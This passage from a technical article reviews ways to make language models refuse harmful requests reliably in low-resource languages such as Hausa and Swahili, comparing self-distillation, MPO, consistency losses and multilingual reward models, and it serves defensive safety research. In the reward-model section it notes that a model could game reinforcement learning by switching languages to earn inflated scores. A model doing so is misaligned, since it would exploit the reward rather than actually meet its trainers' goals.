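The weight $w_t$ is the teacher's certainty multiplied by the student's disagreement, which is 1 minus the probability the student gives the teacher's choice. The weights are then rescaled to average 1. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of only 0.2, the weight before rescaling is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A filler word with a certainty of 0.5 and a student probability of 0.9 gets 0.05. This concentrates training on the words that decide whether the response refuses.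 Qwen's average failure rate over ten languages fell from 21.7% to 11.1% with equal weights and to 10.0% with these weights, so the weighting helps, but most of the gain remains without it.

Much of the benefit comes from showing the model the English request. Qwen's average failure rate was 5.7% when it saw the request, without any training. Self-distillation teaches the model to respond as if it had seen the English request. Giving Llama's teacher a ready-made refusal instead reduced failures less and lowered the exam score to 18.6%, so copying refusals seems to do more harm than passing on the model's own judgement.

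Self-distillation avoids the cost of generating responses with GPT-4o, which the researchers put at $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference pairs. That is a considerable saving for a small team.

Self-distillation can't teach a model a language it barely knows. After self-distillation, Qwen's failure rate in Swahili was 67.6%, with 61.0 points from invalid responses and 6.7 from unsafe ones. In one example from the paper, both the untuned model and the DPO model mistook a Swahili request about selling a relative for sex for a question about wedding costs, then repeated a phrase endlessly. The paper labels this reasoning unsafe, but it looks more like a failure to understand Swahili. The self-distilled model reasoned correctly in English that it should refuse but couldn't write the refusal, which suggests that Qwen needs more Swahili text.

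Errors in the prompts would still matter. If translation made a harmful request harmless in Hausa, the teacher would still receive the harmful English version and would train the student to refuse the harmless Hausa one. The study used proofread prompts, so it doesn't show how well the method works with uncorrected translations. The method also assumes that the model already refuses reliably in English.

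### Borrowing preferences or representations from English

Reward-gap optimisation, usually called MPO, borrows the strength of the model's English preference. Let $\Delta$ be how much more probable the model finds a refusal than a harmful answer, on a logarithmic scale. In simplified form, the method minimises

$$L = (\Delta_{\text{Hausa}} - \Delta_{\text{English}})^2$$

If the English gap is 4 and the Hausa gap is 1, the penalty is 9. Raising the Hausa gap to 3 cuts the penalty to 1.

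Reversed labels do little damage here. If someone swaps the labels in the English pair and the Hausa translation inherits the mistake, both gaps change sign and the penalty stays the same. This may help explain why Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that the method beats DPO under noisy conditions. A bigger threat is translation that makes a harmful answer harmless in Hausa, because the English gap still trains the model to strongly disprefer that answer, and the model learns to reject acceptable help.

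MPO needs preference pairs in each target language, although the review also describes it as avoiding them. Computing the reward gap for Hausa takes both a refusal and a harmful answer in Hausa, and the self-distillation researchers generated such pairs to run MPO. On Qwen, the average failure rate across ten languages was 12.4% with MPO and 19.5% with DPO. On Llama, MPO did worse than DPO, at 11.8% compared with 8.4%, and failures in Bengali rose.

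Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, instead use the model's English representations. They add a consistency loss to ordinary safety training to make the model's internal vectors for the same prompt in different languages point the same way. If the English vector is (1, 2) and the Hausa one is (2, 1), training turns the two towards each other. The training responses can then be in English alone, because a Hausa request whose vector is similar to its English counterpart's should trigger the same refusal.

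This approach suits a model that recognises harm in Hausa but represents it differently than in English. It depends on accurate prompt translations, since a mistranslated prompt would teach the model to represent two unrelated requests similarly. It also doesn't directly teach the model how to word a refusal in Hausa. Both this method and MPO are likely to be weaker on harms with no close English equivalent, such as a local slur.

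### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need written refusals either, because the model generates its own responses for a reward model to score. The reward model is then the main source of noise. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the usual definition of its accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

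Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, ICML position paper, 2026) report that reward models are 49–50% accurate in low-resource languages. They conclude that reinforcement learning has no signal to follow there. If a reward model's mistakes act like preference pairs with reversed labels, its 63.3% accuracy in high-resource languages leaves about 27% of the signal, and 50% accuracy leaves none.

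Lucas and colleagues say the figure comes mainly from the 2024 experiment by Shen and colleagues and needs replication. That experiment used uncorrected translations, which may have made good and bad responses harder to tell apart. Elsewhere in the paper, Lucas and colleagues write that accuracy stays at chance regardless of model scale, but results from one small model can't establish that.

Newer reward models do much better in some languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four of them on professionally translated pairs in 23 languages, and accuracy often exceeded 90%. The languages include Hindi, Hebrew and Ukrainian, but none with as little text as Hausa. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tested one of the four, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in Bodo, a low-resource language of India. For a request for help with hot-wiring cars,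 the model scored the unsafe response higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64). Across many prompts, the scores of safe and unsafe Bodo responses largely overlapped.

Ghosal and colleagues put labelled examples from related, better-resourced languages in front of each response before the reward model scored it. Each example was a single response marked good or bad, as in KTO. Adding these examples raised the reward model's accuracy by 24 points in Santali, another low-resource language of India, without retraining.

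Zhou and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy still gave the same content higher scores in languages with less text online. In one case, a response that accepted the false premise of a loaded question scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although the model ranked the better response first in both languages. During reinforcement learning, a model could therefore earn a higher reward by switching languages. Comparing each response only with others to the same prompt would cancel a uniform shift in scores, but only if all the responses are in the same language. A team should therefore also penalise replies in the wrong language.

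Training a reward model on more languages may also improve its accuracy. *mR3* (Wijaya and Winata, 2025) describes a reward model trained on 72 languages that outperforms one up to nine times its size on multilingual tests. Chance-level accuracy is therefore not inevitable, but it is a risk to test for in each language. On 200 checked Hausa pairs, random guessing would score 50%, give or take about 7 points, so a team should want a result well above 57% before it tries reinforcement learning.

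### Matching the objective to the data

Few of these objectives have been tested on deliberately noisy safety data in a low-resource language, so several of the matches below are inferred from the formulas.

| What the team has | Objective to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals in good Hausa | SFT, with harmless examples mixed in | Tests in several African languages |
| Corrected refusals plus many uncorrected ones | SFT on both, after removing broken refusals | One Hausa test of the mixture; argument for the removal |
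| Pairs of a clear refusal and a harmful answer | SFT, then DPO | Tests, with results that vary by model |
| Pairs of two similar refusals | SFT on the better one | Argument from the gradient |
| Pairs with many reversed labels | Relabel or drop them; rDPO if that is impossible | Argument; tests of rDPO disagree |
| Good and bad responses that don't form pairs | SFT, then KTO | A test in Singlish; argument for Hausa |
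| Checked prompts, no responses, and a model that refuses well in English and can write the language | Self-distillation | Tests with proofread prompts |
| Checked prompts and responses only in English | Consistency loss | Tests by its developers; argument for Hausa |
| A reward model near 50% on checked pairs | No reinforcement learning | One test, in which it did worse than SFT |
| A model that mostly writes garble | More raw text before any of these | Argument, supported by Qwen's Swahili results |
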